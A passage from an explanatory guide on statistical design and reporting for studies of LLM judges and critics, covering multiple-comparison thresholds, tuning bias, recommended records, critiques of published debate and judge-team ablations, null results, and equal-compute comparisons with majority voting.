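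A stricter threshold requires more data. If the company chooses six comparisons in advance, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0083. Detecting an effect at that threshold with 80% power takes about 2,000 items instead of 1,300. Naming one main comparison, such as the critic against votes that cost the same, avoids the need for the extra items.

Choosing the best settings on the test data causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tries one to five rounds of criticism on 400 items, and all five settings are equally accurate. If, for any two settings, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of items, the setting that scores highest will seem, on average, about 1.6 points more accurate than it is. The researcher should therefore choose the number of rounds, the prompts and the rules for reading replies on separate items. The researcher should also tune the simpler arms just as carefully,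 since a well-tuned critic will often beat a judge whose prompt nobody has improved.

### What to report

Yang and colleagues propose a minimum set of records for any study of LLM judges, including the number of readable verdicts, the rule for handling unreadable ones and the correlation between votes. A study of a critic needs a few more records.

| Information to report | Problem it can reveal |
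|---|---|
| Number of items, and how many share a source question | Less independent evidence than the total suggests |
| Unreadable replies in each arm, and how the software treated them | A gain produced by the software |
| First verdict, critique and final verdict in every run | A critic that spoils nearly as many verdicts as it corrects |
| Tokens and money each arm actually used | An unequal comparison |
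| Items that changed in each direction, with a confidence interval | A gain that chance could explain |
| Agreement on reruns and after swapping the answers | A loss of stability behind a gain in accuracy |
| Every setting tried, and the items used to choose among them | A winner chosen partly by luck |

### Checking two published ablations

Lin and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds in a safety evaluator, using 111 responses to each of 100 harmful requests. If results for the same request had a correlation of 0.05, the 11,100 responses would carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. The gain from debate is large enough that it would still be clear with that smaller effective sample.

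They also chose three rounds using the same responses on which they reported the result. This matters little here, because four and five rounds scored almost as well. It matters more that they did not compare the system with votes that use as much compute, and that they never removed only the step that selects relevant safety concerns from the version without debate. They removed that step from the three-round version, but in the version without debate they removed it only together with two other steps. The ablation therefore cannot show whether debate partly substitutes for that step. On a second dataset, the full system scored higher than an older system with several agents (kappa of 0.684 against 0.601), but they did not test a version without debate there.

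Salimi and colleagues handled repetition better, running every version of their team of judges five times. They report that precision had a standard deviation of 0.00 for the final version and 0.04 for a single call. These figures measure prediction noise on the same 177 ideas, and new ideas would add data noise. If one system was right and the other wrong on 15% of items, a single run on 177 items would have 80% power only if their accuracy differed by about eight points or more. The final version and a single call differed by four.

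Their ablation also removed one role at a time. It shows that the system could do without the Critic when the Analyst was present, but they didn't test a version without both, so the Analyst may already have been doing much of the Critic's work. They also used the same 177 ideas to choose the final version and to test it. This is a more serious problem here than for Lin and colleagues, because the test set was so small and they had tried so many prompts.

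### Reading a null result

A non-significant result can mean that the critic does nothing or that the study was too small. The confidence interval helps to tell which. In the 400-item pilot, the interval for the gain runs from −0.8 to +6.8 points, so the pilot neither establishes a gain nor rules out a large one. If a study with 1,300 items found a gain of 0.2 points, the interval would run from about −1.9 to +2.3. The company could then conclude that the critic does not add the 3 points it wanted, though a smaller gain would remain possible.

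*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a good model for wording a null result. The researchers had a judge re-examine 500 citations with identical prompts after its tools had changed, and tested whether the changed verdicts were concentrated in particular experimental conditions. With about 62 citations per condition, they found no significant difference, which they reported as "no detectable differentiality at this power". The flip rate was about 17% in one period and 16% in another, but the kinds of changes differed.

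The same can happen with a critic. If it corrects 90 verdicts and makes 90 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although 180 verdicts have changed. The critic might still be useful if the company could predict which changes to accept, but testing that would require new items.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues report their null results with similar care in *MADA-RL* (2026). They trained small models to correct other models' answers to mathematics problems, using a reward that favours critics that are right when the first answers are wrong. Replacing this reward with a standard one lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from a 1.8-point loss to a 0.2-point gain. They conclude that the special reward's contribution to accuracy is within the noise at ten runs per version.

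As further support, they note that their critics corrected wrong answers on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested. But the untrained model's rate was 18.5%, and another model's was 19.3%. The comparison also leaves out how often critics change right answers to wrong ones, and a correction rate means little without that figure.

### Reading a gain in accuracy with a loss of stability

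Asking a judge for a written critique may make it more accurate but less repeatable. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges that added a critique after the verdict were the most accurate in five of eight settings, but judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable.

Whether this matters depends on what the company does with the verdicts. If it is choosing between two versions of its chatbot, it can average the verdicts over many conversations. In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, Mishler tested an evaluator on AI agents that play the word game Wordle. Among games by the same agent, the evaluator's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with the results. After averaging over each agent's games, the correlation was 0.96, and the evaluator picked the better of two agents 87% of the time. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently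 favour one version, so the company should check whether the critic's changes do this, for example because one version's replies are longer.

The loss of stability matters when each verdict has its own consequences, such as deciding whether a person reviews a complaint. Taking a majority vote over several complete runs of the judge and critic can recover some of that stability. In the earlier example, a useful but erratic critic raised accuracy from 70% to 78%, but two runs agreed on only 72% of items. A majority vote over five runs would be right 84% of the time, and two such votes would agree on 84% of items. This takes five times as much compute, so the fair comparison is with a judge alone that also gets five times its earlier compute.

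### Reading a gain that vanishes under equal compute

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debated for three rounds. They beat a single model by 3.3 points on school mathematics problems, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions, all highly significant differences. The paper then compared debate with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Debate had no advantage over voting on mathematics or general knowledge, and voting beat it by 2.3 points on common-sense questions.

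In every case, the debates corrected more answers than they spoiled, but voting achieved at least as much on the same budget without any discussion. Someone who read only the debate transcripts, without this comparison, could reasonably have credited the discussion with the gain. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several other studies in which self-correction or one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate at the same budget.

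These tests were of answering questions, but *SLMJury* found something similar for judges. Its best debate at the standard token limit was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for the same model judging alone at that limit and 89.6% for the best single judge.

If the company finds that its critic is about as accurate as votes that cost the same, the votes are usually the better choice because they can run at the same time, while a critic has to wait for the first verdict. Before dropping the critic, the company could repeat the comparison at a larger budget. Adding votes from one model soon stops helping when their errors coincide, but a critic with better information might keep improving the verdicts.
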